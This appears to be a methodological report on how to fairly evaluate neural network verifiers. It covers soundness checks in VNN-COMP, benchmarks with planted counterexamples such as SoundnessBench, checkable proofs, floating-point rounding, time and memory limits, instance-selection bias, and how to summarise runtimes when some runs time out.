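The exact input check stops a tolerance from enlarging the input set. A checker that accepted inputs up to 10⁻⁶ beyond the edge would accept x = 1.000001 as a counterexample to "y is at most 1", although that input is not in the set. Putting near misses in a separate class keeps a tool that found a real violation from losing points because the reference run rounded differently. It also keeps a correct proof from being counted as an error because of a near miss.

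Two tools can still receive full points for opposite answers, so readers can no longer tell from the points which answer was right. Anyone who reuses the competition's results should count near misses separately and treat the property as disputed when another tool answered "safe".

In doubtful cases, the rule also favours the tool that answers "safe". If the organisers had applied it in 2025, SobolBox's 382 disputed answers on safeNLP would probably have stood, because the counterexamples against them needed a tolerance to count. Developers who know the rule can search for clearer violations. Kaulen and colleagues hope for research on counterexamples that remain valid across different hardware.

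A fixed reference environment does not remove the dependence on rounding. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the environment's output is itself rounded, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may pass or fail because of software details. The processor can also vary, because the organisers use the machine type each team chose.

The tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is absolute, so how strict it is depends on the scale of the network's outputs. Dividing all the weights and constants in a classifier's last layer by 1,000 doesn't change the label of any image. But a counterexample that fell short by 0.05 then falls short by only 0.00005, which is within the tolerance.

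For small ReLU networks, an evaluator can settle borderline cases by repeating the run with exact fractions. This works because the stored weights are fractions and the network only adds, multiplies and takes maxima. The result is exact for the mathematical function, but it may differ from what a particular machine computes.

### Looking for disagreement between tools

The easiest way to check a "safe" answer is to see whether another tool found a counterexample for the same instance. This needs no further runs, but it can't expose a wrong answer if no tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from VNN-COMP 2023. The verifier Marabou answered "safe" on every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers built around attention. No participant found a counterexample, but the claims later turned out to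 be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

That benchmark was poorly suited to catching such errors. Its proposers wanted difficult proofs, so they left out images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. They now warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

CIFAR100 was better in this respect because its proposers kept some instances with known adversarial examples, by their account around 18 per cent, or about 36 of the 200. NNV answered "safe" on all but ten instances in 2025, so at least 26 of its answers would be false if that share is right. The tolerant rule caught 19 false answers. NNV's developers use a probabilistic method for some larger networks, which may explain these errors.

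Undecided runs also weaken the check. If every other tool times out on an instance, no result contradicts a false "safe". A tool's unique proofs are often its most impressive results, but they are the least tested. A comparison should therefore show how many of each tool's "safe" answers another sound tool also proved. The evaluator can then run a long attack on the remaining instances, with more restarts than any of the tools used.

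Agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they share code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, so a bug in it could lead both tools to the same false proof. Troxell and colleagues object more generally to the custom of treating an instance as safe when no tool has produced a valid counterexample, because this assumes that the tools are sound, which the comparison should test.

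Developers can catch some bugs earlier by comparing a tool's bounds with real outputs. ACT, another entrant in 2026, runs sampled inputs through the network and checks that the outputs lie within its bounds. If a tool computes an upper bound of 0.6 for y = |x|, the input 0.7 exposes the bug because its output is 0.7. The check finds this bug even when the property is "y is at most 1.5" and the tool's "safe" answer is correct.

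### Instances with known answers

Evaluators can build instances whose answers they know in advance, so that they don't have to rely on the tools for the right answer. To catch false "safe" answers, they need violated properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. If an attack finds a counterexample immediately, the tool prints "unsafe" without running the code that constructs proofs.

SoundnessBench supplies such instances by training networks with hidden counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues start with an input and its correct label, choose a random point within the permitted distance of the input, and assign it a wrong label. They train the network to give the wrong label at that point and the right label nearly everywhere else. These aims conflict, so the training needed two adjustments.

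The first adjustment limits how wrong the network is at the hidden point. An ordinary training loss would keep increasing the lead of the wrong class, which makes the counterexample easier to find. Zhou and colleagues instead use a loss of the form

$$\max(0,\; s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}} + \lambda)$$

where the two scores belong to the right class and the chosen wrong class. The loss falls to zero once the wrong class leads by λ, so there is no reason to increase the lead further.

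The second adjustment is to train the network on attacks from several recent rounds together. Each round attacks the network at inputs around the hidden point and corrects the errors it finds, but a correction for one attack can undo an earlier one. After training, Zhou and colleagues run a stronger attack and discard every instance where it finds a counterexample. They also discard instances where the hidden point did not become a counterexample.

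The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes ordinary instances without a planted counterexample, so developers can't assume every property is violated. Zhou and colleagues used it to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The result for α,β-CROWN is especially credible because its team leader co-wrote the paper.

VNN-COMP 2025 included a 50-instance version of SoundnessBench, and the benchmark's proposers announced that all 50 properties were violated. α,β-CROWN, whose own team had proposed the benchmark, found a counterexample for each. NeuralSAT found 30 but answered "safe" on 12 others, and CORA found none and answered "safe" on 18. Under the zero-tolerance rule, all 30 "safe" answers earned points, although no instance was safe. They counted as errors only when the tolerance was applied. Evaluators who know the right answer should score against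 it, whether or not a competitor supplies a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore this for future competitions.

SoundnessBench can expose an unsound tool, but a good result doesn't prove a tool sound. Its planted instances are all unsafe, so they can't show whether a tool can prove a true property. The SAT ReLU benchmark has equal numbers of safe and unsafe instances. Its 100 networks encode logical formulas in which each clause joins three conditions with "or". Half the formulas have a solution, and the answers are known from how the formulas were generated.

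Each variable in the formula becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. For example, a ReLU node can test the clause "a or not b or c" by computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - (1 - b) - c)$$

If a and c are 0 and b is 1, the clause is false and the node outputs 1. For every other combination of zeros and ones, it outputs 0. Other nodes detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, and the specification rules those inputs out. A counterexample then exists if and only if the formula has a solution.

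In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 instances correctly. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only nine of the 50 safe properties. SobolBox found ten counterexamples and gave 33 wrong answers. All results were the same under both tolerance rules, presumably because the solutions consist of exact zeros and ones, which produce little rounding error.

Some constructions make a property safe no matter how large the network is. VeriStress-GT, the framework by Troxell and colleagues, has one that begins with the function

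$$t + \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \beta)$$

For every x between α and β, both ReLU terms are zero and the result is t. If all permitted inputs lie in this range, any network placed after this function always receives t, so its output is constant. The designer only has to check that the label is right for t. A verifier has to establish the same thing by bounding the nodes, and the designer can make this harder by adding layers.

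VeriStress-GT's instances are all meant to be safe, so they expose false "unsafe" answers and missing proofs. Detecting false "safe" answers requires unsafe instances, which one of the constructions could be adapted to make. It computes the largest distance r within which a network's label cannot change. Any ε below r gives a safe property, so an ε slightly above r should give an unsafe property that is hard to distinguish from the safe one. The two values of ε should not be too close together, because the solver that computes r has numerical tolerances. Troxell and colleagues report finding several numerical tolerance problems and one implementation bug in popular verifiers.

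For very small programs in NeuroCodeBench 2.0, such as single activation functions, Manino and colleagues found the right answers by trying every possible input. A computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion values of one 32-bit input, but two such inputs have more than 10¹⁹ combinations.

### Proofs that a program can check

Test instances show only whether a tool makes mistakes on those instances, not whether its "safe" answer on a real network is true. Confirming that answer would require the tool to output a proof that a simpler program can check.

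The property "y is at most 1.5" shows what such a proof could contain. After the split at zero, y equals x on the right half. A counterexample there would need x ≤ 1 and x > 1.5. Writing the second condition as −x < −1.5 and adding the two gives

$$0 < -0.5$$

which is impossible. On the left half, y equals −x, so a counterexample would need −x ≤ 1 and x < −1.5. Adding these gives the same contradiction. The proof file would record the split and, for each half, which inequalities to add and how to weight them. The checker would confirm that the two halves cover the whole set, that the inequalities match the network and the property, and that the sums are correct.

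The method extends to larger ReLU networks because the network is linear once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them produces a contradiction of this kind. Finding the splits and weights may take hours, but checking each sum needs only multiplication and addition, which the checker can do with exact fractions. A bug in the verifier's search therefore cannot produce a false proof that passes the check.

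Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal for the competition. They point to several projects on proof generation, including *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* by Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025). Zhou and colleagues note that a proof-producing verifier checks its own answers but cannot test independently developed tools. Each developer would have to add proof generation to their own tool.

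Proofs also take space and time. A branch-and-bound proof needs an entry for every final piece, so a run that ends with a million pieces needs a million entries. If the time limit includes writing the proof, some "safe" answers may become timeouts. An evaluator who compares a proof-producing tool with an ordinary one should report the proof-producing tool's results with and without proofs.

### Exact arithmetic and the deployed program

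Even a checked proof may not apply to the program that runs, because most verifiers ignore the program's rounding. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, it can be proved that a larger input never gives a smaller output. With 32-bit numbers, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994, so the proof does not hold for the program.

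According to earlier work cited by Manino and colleagues, such errors in whole networks are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that neural network verifiers produce. The ONNX file leaves out implementation details that affect rounding. On a borderline instance, one tool may therefore be right that the mathematical function is safe, while another has a counterexample that works on the actual machine.

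Some tools account for rounding, commonly by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the enclosure also contains the rounded results. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but their 2026 description limits the claim to runs on an ordinary processor. The same tool can therefore give a stronger guarantee on one machine than on another, so the log's field for the type of guarantee should record whether the guarantee covers rounding.

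Benchmark designers can avoid many of these disputes by asking tools to prove that the right class leads by a small margin, for example at least 0.001, rather than only that it has the highest score. Small rounding differences could then no longer overturn a "safe" answer. A counterexample to this stronger property might still get the right label, so the designer would accept an "unsafe" answer only if a wrong class leads by the same margin, and would leave out instances known to fall in between.

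## Setting time limits and measuring time

Verifiers take longer to run when their guarantees cover rounding errors. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, put the slowdown at up to 64 times compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. ERAN, one of the tools in that competition, used 64-bit numbers, which can be 16 times slower on some graphics processors, and needed four times as many operations. Under the same time limit, a tool with this guarantee may time out on properties that a tool without it answers. Running times are therefore comparable only between tools that offer the same guarantee, and only if the evaluator has chosen the clock, the machine and the time limit before the first run.

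### Which clock to use

Elapsed time, or wall-clock time, runs from the start of a program to its end. Processor time, or CPU time, is the sum of the time each core spent working. A tool that keeps eight cores busy for 10 seconds takes 10 seconds of elapsed time and 80 seconds of processor time. Elapsed time is how long users wait, while processor time is closer to the amount of computing they pay for. A tool can't reduce its processor time just by spreading the work over more cores.

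VNN-COMP limits elapsed time, so a run with a 116-second limit on a machine with 64 virtual cores can use up to 7,424 seconds of processor time, or just over two hours. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, which contains the 2026 rules of the main competition for software verifiers, limits processor time. Each run gets 15 minutes, summed over all the processes the tool starts, on four processing units. A tool that keeps all four busy reaches the limit after 225 seconds. A tool that hangs uses no processor time and would never reach the limit, so the organisers kill it after 15 minutes of elapsed time and record 15 minutes as its running time.

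CPU time leaves out work done on a GPU, so it would understate how much computation most of the leading neural network verifiers use. Elapsed time covers both CPU and GPU tools and is the better choice for the limit, but the log should contain both times.

Measurements of both processor time and elapsed time can be wrong. Standard Linux timing commands count a child process only if it has ended and its parent has waited for it. If a verifier starts an external solver and kills it once the answer is known, most of the processor time may be missing from the record. Linux control groups, a kernel feature that tracks a program together with all its children, solve this problem. BenchExec, the open-source program used for SV-COMP's runs, uses them. The system clock can also jump when the computer corrects it, so measuring elapsed time requires a clock that only moves forward.

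### Several runs on one machine

Evaluators often run several instances in parallel to save time. *Reliable Benchmarking* (Wendler, Beyer and Löwe, 2026) lists parallel runs among the difficulties that remain when benchmarking solvers and verifiers, even though these tools need no network or user input. Runs assigned to different cores still share caches, memory connections and sometimes parts of a core.

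Measurements with the software verifier CPAChecker indicate roughly how large the effect is. Each run had one virtual core on a server with two eight-core processors, and the measurements cover the 2,414 programs that CPAChecker solved.

| Change in the set-up | Increase in processor time |
|---|---|
| two runs share a physical core instead of having one each | 53% |
| eight runs on one processor instead of one | 22% |
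| the same, with automatic frequency boosting switched on | 39% |
| eight runs on each of the two processors instead of on one only | 14% |
| each run uses memory attached to the other processor | 6.8% |

These percentages apply to one tool on one machine, but they are large enough to change results. A slowdown of 53 per cent lengthens an 80-second run to 122 seconds, which exceeds a 116-second limit and counts as a timeout. The safest arrangement is one run at a time on each machine. If that takes too long, the evaluator should assign each run its own physical cores and nearby memory, switch off frequency boosting, and use the same arrangement for every tool.

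### Equal hardware or equal cost

VNN-COMP's organisers rent machines from Amazon Web Services and let each team choose from a list of machines with equal cost. Ladner and colleagues give the list for 2026:

| Machine | Virtual cores | Memory | Graphics processor | Tools that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |

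The three tools on the machine without a GPU were nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple. Equal cost is a sensible standard because it treats a GPU and extra CPU cores as two ways to spend the same money. But it ties the results to one provider's prices, and it doesn't suit every design. ERAN needs both a strong GPU and a strong CPU, and its developers reported in 2021 that one slowed the other down on the competition's GPU machine.

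König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared robustness verifiers on 79 image classifiers and found it hard to compare CPU-based and GPU-based tools without bias. A CPU-based verifier can work on a separate instance on each core, whereas a GPU-based one uses the whole GPU for a single instance. Suppose a CPU-based tool needs 60 seconds per instance with 64 cores and 640 seconds with one core. Running 64 instances one after another on all the cores takes 64 minutes, while running them in parallel, one per core, takes under 11 minutes if the runs don't slow each other down. But with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, every parallel run would count as a timeout.

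König and colleagues therefore analysed the two groups together and separately. This is good practice when readers may not own a graphics processor. Readers with many properties to verify also need to know how many instances a machine can finish in a day, which a time limit on each run doesn't measure.

### Memory limits

The choice of machine also determines the memory limit in VNN-COMP, so teams on the m5 machine had twice as much main memory as those on the g5. SV-COMP gives every run 15 GB. An explicit limit is worth setting even on a large machine, because otherwise the memory available to a tool depends on what other programs are using, which changes from run to run.

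The limit has to cover all of a tool's processes together. The usual Linux command, ulimit, limits each process separately, so a tool with eight processes could use eight times the intended amount. The evaluator should also switch off swapping, which moves data from memory to disk when memory runs short. Swapping can slow a run so much that a lack of memory is logged as a timeout.

Graphics memory needs its own entry in the log. Many GPU-based verifiers bound a batch of regions at once, and a larger batch usually speeds up the search but uses more memory. Agate's developer reduced the batch size for benchmarks with large networks. On a card with less memory, a smaller batch size may keep a tool from running out of memory but make it take longer to finish.

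### Start-up time

Before a verifier begins work on an instance, it may have to load libraries and claim the graphics processor. Bak and colleagues note that this can take about five seconds for a tool built on TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, while some ACAS Xu properties take less than a second to verify. VNN-COMP's organisers estimate start-up by running each tool on trivial networks and taking its shortest time. In 2026 the results ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. If the time limit included start-up, the tools would have the following time left for verification:

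| Tool | Start-up | Left of 20 s | Share lost | Left of 116 s | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 0.9 s | 19.1 s | 4.5% | 115.1 s | 0.8% |
| α,β-CROWN | 5.6 s | 14.4 s | 28% | 110.4 s | 4.8% |
| ACT | 10.9 s | 9.1 s | 54.5% | 105.1 s | 9.4% |

The time limit is 20 seconds on safeNLP and 116 seconds on ACAS Xu. If start-up counted towards these limits, ACT would have less than half as much working time as nnenum on safeNLP, but 91 per cent as much on ACAS Xu. The organisers prevented this loss of time in 2026 by adjusting each tool's limits for its start-up.

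Whether to subtract start-up time depends on the user. Someone checking a single property has to wait for the tool to start, but someone checking many would prefer to start it only once. Restarting ACT for each of the 1,080 safeNLP instances takes about 3.3 hours in total. Ladner and colleagues mention a batch mode as an idea for future competitions. Until tools support one, an evaluator can report start-up time separately so that readers can add it back.

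The correction can also be wrong for some runs. In 2021 some tools took longer to start with a GPU than without one, but the organisers had subtracted the same figure from all of a tool's runs. This put the GPU runs at a disadvantage, so the organisers published a second set of results with a separate figure for each mode. Measuring overhead on trivial networks also misses any overhead that grows with the network, such as the time to load the 138 million parameters of VGGNet16, the largest network in the 2026 competition.

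Small timing errors mattered more in 2021 than in 2026, because the two fastest tools on each instance earned extra points in 2021. The organisers counted any time under one second as one second and treated gaps of up to 0.2 seconds as ties. Speed earned no extra points in 2026, so a timing error could affect the score only if a run ended close to its time limit.

### The cutoff and the six-hour budget

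In VNN-COMP, the proposer of a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance. A benchmark's limits may total at most six hours (21,600 seconds), so a proposer who wants more instances has to give each one less time.

| Benchmark | Instances | Limit per instance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 20 s | 21,600 s |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 21,576 s |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | 45 | 480 s | 21,600 s |

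The 116-second limit for ACAS Xu comes from this division, not from an aircraft requirement. The original verification times for these properties ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Benchmarks can exceed the budget, however. The published statistics for 2026 list 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf.

Some proposers had other reasons for their limits. The CORA team gave its benchmark a short limit, averaging 30 seconds per instance, to encourage fast verification. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks to make the same property harder to prove. Its proposers used earlier results to shorten the limits for the original instances, then allowed three times as long for the rewritten ones. Basing limits on earlier results is efficient, but it may favour tools similar to those that produced the results.

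An evaluator without a six-hour budget should start from how long the intended users can wait. If that is unclear, the evaluator should use the longest cutoff that the available computing time allows and save every finishing time. The evaluator can then work out which runs would have finished within a shorter limit, which is impossible for a limit longer than the one used. The cutoff matters because it affects average running times, and because the tool that leads after ten seconds may not lead after ten minutes.

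An evaluator can use a long experiment to determine results for a shorter time limit only if the tool behaves the same way under both limits. VNN-COMP passes the time limit to the tool as an input, and some tools adjust their strategy to it. In 2021, α,β-CROWN used an exact solver to tighten the bounds of as many nodes as its time limit allowed before it began to split. A tool given 1,000 seconds may spend the first 200 on preparation, and would look worse at 100 seconds than if its limit had been 100 seconds. For tools like this, the evaluator has to repeat the experiment with the shorter limit.

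### Choosing instances by running time

Many instances are so easy that every tool solves them, and others are so hard that none does. Benchmark proposers often run a verifier first and use its results to pick instances of intermediate difficulty, but this can favour or penalise that verifier.

The proposer of Challenging Certified Training, a new benchmark in 2026, selected its instances by how long α,β-CROWN ran on them in the 60,000 runs mentioned earlier, which had a cutoff of 1,000 seconds. For each of the six image classifiers, he drew two properties that took up to 10 seconds, two that took between 10 and 100, three that took between 100 and 1,000, and three that timed out. α,β-CROWN therefore timed out on 18 of the 60 instances, or 30 per cent, compared with 4.99 per cent in the full pool.

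A small invented example shows the effect. In a pool of 100 instances, tool A times out on ten, tool B times out on ten others, and both solve the remaining 80. The tools are equally good, but the selection decides which one looks better:

| Instances selected | Number | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole pool | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| A's ten timeouts, plus nine typical instances that A solved | 19 | 9 | 18 |
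| only the nine typical instances that A solved | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| five timeouts of each tool, plus eight that both solved | 18 | 13 | 13 |

Including many of A's timeouts makes A look much worse than B, because nobody searched for B's timeouts. Leaving them out biases the comparison in A's favor by giving A a perfect score. The bias disappears if both tools struggle with exactly the same instances.

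In Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN was in the position of tool A in the second row. It still came first, solving 38 instances, while Vibecheck solved 33 and NeuralSAT 20. Its lead might have been larger on a random sample, depending on how far the tools' difficult instances overlap. The shorter time limit also affected its result, since the benchmark's budget allowed an average of only 360 seconds per instance instead of 1,000. α,β-CROWN had solved 42 of the 60 instances in the selection runs, so it failed on at least four of these in the competition.

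A related practice is to filter out easy instances. The CIFAR100 benchmark excludes properties that CROWN, the bounding method on which α,β-CROWN is built, could already verify. SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and an optimised version of it, proved none of the remaining properties in 2026, while NNV, PyRAT and Bright each proved about 90. On the CORA benchmark, whose description mentions no such filter, SuperSimple proved 21 properties and the winner 25. SuperSimple's lack of a graphics processor may explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks, since the CIFAR100 networks are much larger. Even so, because of the filter, its score of zero on CIFAR100 is weak evidence of how well CROWN works on an unfiltered set of images.

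Selecting instances with several verifiers reduces the bias. The evaluator runs verifiers that use different methods on the same pool, or on a random part of it if the pool is too large, and draws equal numbers from the instances that each one failed to solve. Verifiers that share a bounding library should count as one, because they are likely to fail on the same instances. A verifier that took no part in the selection can still gain or lose from it, so a benchmark should also include a random sample, with its results in a separate column.

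The evaluator should also rerun the tools used for selection when making the comparison. Some of their earlier timeouts may have happened by chance, and reusing the old times would carry those timeouts into the results.

Three instances represent the 1,433 timeouts on one of the six classifiers, and three represent the 132 timeouts on another. Each instance stands for about 478 properties on the first classifier and 44 on the second, but every instance counts equally in the score. If the evaluator publishes the size of every group, readers can correct this distortion by weighting the results and estimate how a tool would perform on the full pool.

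### Tuning

The teams in VNN-COMP know the benchmarks in advance and supply their own settings. NNV's developers choose a suitable method for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning to run on a wide range of the competition's benchmarks.

SV-COMP is stricter and allows each tool only one set of parameters for the whole competition. The tool may not adjust them according to a program's name, hash (a short code calculated from the file) or category. To enforce this, the organisers may rename variables and change comments in the code. A tool may still react to a program's features, such as the standard functions it calls.

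König and colleagues describe using tuned and default settings as different points of view. Tuned results show what a method can achieve with its developers' help, while default results are closer to what most users will get, since they may not know how to tune the tool. Both are useful, but a comparison shouldn't mix them. A common mistake is to tune a new tool carefully and run the others with default settings. If the evaluator tunes at all, each tool should get the same amount of tuning time, on instances that don't count towards the result. Ladner and colleagues want less tuning in future competitions.

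### Repeated runs

Many tools make random choices, especially in the search for counterexamples. Suppose a search finds a particular counterexample in 30 per cent of runs. One run has a 30 per cent chance of success, but the best of five runs has a chance of

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

Reporting the best of five runs for each instance therefore makes the tool look almost three times as successful, unless the evaluator also counts the time for all five. It is fairer to report the average number of instances solved per run. On 100 instances of this kind, a single run would solve 30 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so a lead of five instances over another tool could easily be due to chance.

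Tools without random choices can also vary from run to run, because parallel threads finish in a different order. This matters mostly for runs that end near the cutoff.

The time limits in the 2026 competition add up to 147.5 hours, so running every instance five times could occupy one machine for 31 days per tool. It takes less time to repeat a random sample of instances with several seeds and report how much the results vary. Rerunning only the timeouts would be a mistake, because a second attempt could add solved instances but never remove any. An evaluator who reruns timeouts that ended just short of an answer also needs to rerun the successes that finished just before the cutoff.

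## Summarising running times when some runs did not finish

When a run times out, the time in the log is the cutoff, not the time the tool needed. With a cutoff of 100 seconds, the tool might have finished after 101 seconds, after a year or never. Statisticians call such a run censored, because the evaluator knows only that its finishing time exceeds the cutoff. Even one censored run makes a tool's true average running time impossible to calculate, since that run could raise the average by any amount.

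Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, give an example with two algorithms and 100 problems. The first algorithm solves 99 problems in one second each and is still working on the last one after ten days. The second is still working on every problem after ten days. Almost anyone would choose the first algorithm, but its true average running time could be far worse if it needs 100 years for the last problem and the second algorithm finishes each problem just after the tenth day.

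Evaluators therefore report other summaries. These answer different questions, and they can disagree about which tool is faster.

### Five averages of the same runs

Suppose two invented tools, A and B, attempt the same ten instances with a cutoff of 100 seconds. Their times in seconds are:

| Instance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | timeout | timeout |
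| B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 60 | 80 |

PAR-k, the penalised average running time, counts each unsolved run as k times the cutoff. The table below compares it with three simpler averages.

| Summary | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean over each tool's solved runs | 2.5 | 19.2 | How long did this tool's successful runs take? |
| mean over instances both tools solved | 2.5 | 6.5 | Which tool is faster where both succeed? |
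| mean with timeouts counted as 100 s | 22 | 19.2 | How long does a user wait per instance before getting an answer or giving up? |
| PAR-2 | 42 | 19.2 | The same, if a missing answer costs another 100 s |
| PAR-10 | 202 | 19.2 | The same, if a missing answer costs another 900 s |

A looks almost eight times as fast as B in the top row because its average leaves out the two instances it failed to solve, while B's average includes the 60 and 80 seconds it spent solving them. This is survivorship bias. A tool that fails on hard instances is averaged mostly over easy ones. An improvement that let A solve instance 9 in 90 seconds would raise its mean over solved runs from 2.5 to 12.2 seconds, making A look slower.

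The cutoff can also change the ranking. At 50 seconds, B's two slowest runs become timeouts and both tools solve eight instances. With timeouts counted at the cutoff, A now leads with a mean of 12 seconds against 15.2 for B. A also leads under PAR-2 (22 against 25.2) and PAR-10 (102 against 105.2), because both tools have the same number of timeouts and so receive the same penalty.

If the mean counts each unfinished run as the cutoff time, the order of A and B changes at a cutoff of 86 seconds. With a cutoff of 85 seconds, B solves all ten instances and A solves only eight, but A still has the lower mean, at 19.0 seconds against 19.2. Whether A should rank higher depends on how much solving more instances matters relative to speed.

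### An early "unknown" is not a fast run

Tool C solves the first six instances in 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 6 seconds, and returns "unknown" after 0.1 seconds on each of the other four. It is slower than A on every instance it solves, and it solves fewer instances than A or B. The evaluator has to decide what time to enter for the four "unknown" results.

| Summary at a cutoff of 100 s | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
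| mean with each "unknown" at its own 0.1 s | 22 | 19.2 | 2.44 |
| mean with each "unknown" at the cutoff | 22 | 19.2 | 42.4 |
| PAR-2 | 42 | 19.2 | 82.4 |

If the evaluator enters 0.1 seconds, C appears to be the fastest tool by a wide margin because of its failures. A program that printed "unknown" for every instance without reading the network would appear even faster. An average meant to reward answers therefore has to count every undecided run, including crashes and runs that exhausted the memory, at the cutoff or a multiple of it.

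The 0.1 seconds still belongs in the log, because it is machine time the tool used. A user could run C on all ten instances and then run B on the four that C did not solve. This would solve all ten in 180.4 seconds, compared with 192 seconds for B alone, but it saves time only because C fails quickly.

### How few instances every tool solves

Averaging over the instances that every tool solved compares the tools on the same problems, but that set depends on which tools are included. Adding C to the comparison of A and B leaves only six instances and raises the ratio of B's total time to A's from 2.6 to 3, although neither A nor B has changed.

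With real verifiers, the set of properties that all of them solve can be very small or empty. König and colleagues ran five CPU-based verifiers on 2,500 robustness properties of ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. Of these properties, 1,913 were solved by at least one verifier, but only 42 by all five. Of another 2,500 properties, for networks that classify small colour photographs, none were solved by all five.

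The 42 instances are also unrepresentative. Of the 1,913 solvable properties, 169 were unsafe, or 9 per cent. Of the 42 common ones, 38 were unsafe, or 90 per cent. An average over these 42 would mostly measure how quickly the tools find counterexamples, on a benchmark where most of the work consists of proofs. (The split between safe and unsafe is approximate. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, a thesis that includes a later version of the study, notes that verifiers sometimes disagree and that he treated such instances as "unsat".)

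König and colleagues chose a different average. They included every instance that at least one verifier had solved and counted each unsolved run as 3,600 seconds, the cutoff. Subtracting those 3,600-second entries from the published averages gives each tool's approximate mean over its solved runs:

| Verifier | Solved, of 1,913 | Mean with unsolved runs at 3,600 s | Mean over its solved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
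| VeriNet | 1,799 | 263 s | 52 s |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 389 s | 98 s |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 1,801 s | 162 s |
| Neurify | 871 | 1,964 s | 7 s |
| BaBSB | 358 | 3,241 s | 1,682 s |

Neurify would rank first by the last column, about seven times as fast as VeriNet, although VeriNet solved more than twice as many instances. Neurify's figure still suggests that it either succeeds within seconds or fails, so a user could try it briefly before starting a slower tool.

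Leaving out instances that no tool solved also affects the averages. If König and colleagues had included the other 587 properties at 3,600 seconds each, the means would have been about 1,047 seconds for VeriNet and 1,143 for nnenum. The tools' order would stay the same, because every tool's total would grow by the same amount, but nnenum's mean would exceed VeriNet's by 9 per cent instead of 48. An evaluator who reports such a difference should say which instances it covers.

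### A published speed-up restricted by timeouts

Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, had the same problem when they compared two ways of splitting an input set. The older method uses gradients to estimate which input changes the output most, and splits along that input. Their new method uses shadow prices, which measure how much the bound on a node would change if one side of the input set moved slightly. They tested both on the ACAS Xu networks, with a cutoff of three hours per network, and reported the new method's time divided by the old one's, so a ratio below 1 favours the new method.

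| Property | Networks | Timeouts, gradients | Timeouts, shadow prices | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, only networks both methods finished | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.872 |
| 2, all networks tested | 34 | 4 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | below 0.682 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.215 |

For Property 2, the main results give a ratio of 0.872, a saving of 13 per cent, and the appendix gives 0.56, a saving of 44 per cent. The restriction worked against the paper's method because it removed two networks that only that method had finished. In the invented example, the same restriction helped A by removing the two instances that only B had solved, and in both cases it favoured the tool with more timeouts.

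The ratio of 0.56 probably understates the advantage on networks that at least one method could finish. Two networks timed out under both methods, which adds six hours to each side and pulls the ratio towards 1. If the ratio compares total times, with timeouts counted as three hours, leaving out these two networks would lower it to between 0.1 and 0.3.

The entry for Property 6 is a sound way to report a single timeout. The old method needed more than three hours, so the true ratio is below 0.682. The 1.0 for Property 7 gives no information about speed because it is the cutoff divided by itself. Timeouts also censor other measurements. Rubies-Royo and colleagues report the number of regions created before a timeout as a lower bound, and mostly omit the average search depth for those runs because the search was incomplete.

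### Medians, geometric means and ratios

An evaluator who reports the median time doesn't have to choose a penalty for unsolved runs, as long as the tool solves more than half the instances. The evaluator sorts the times with the unsolved runs last and takes the middle. With ten instances, this is the average of the fifth and sixth times, which gives 3 seconds for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. The median doesn't depend on how many of the slower half the tool solved, so C has a better median than B even though C failed on four instances and B on none. For a tool that solves less than half, the evaluator can report only that the median exceeds the cutoff.

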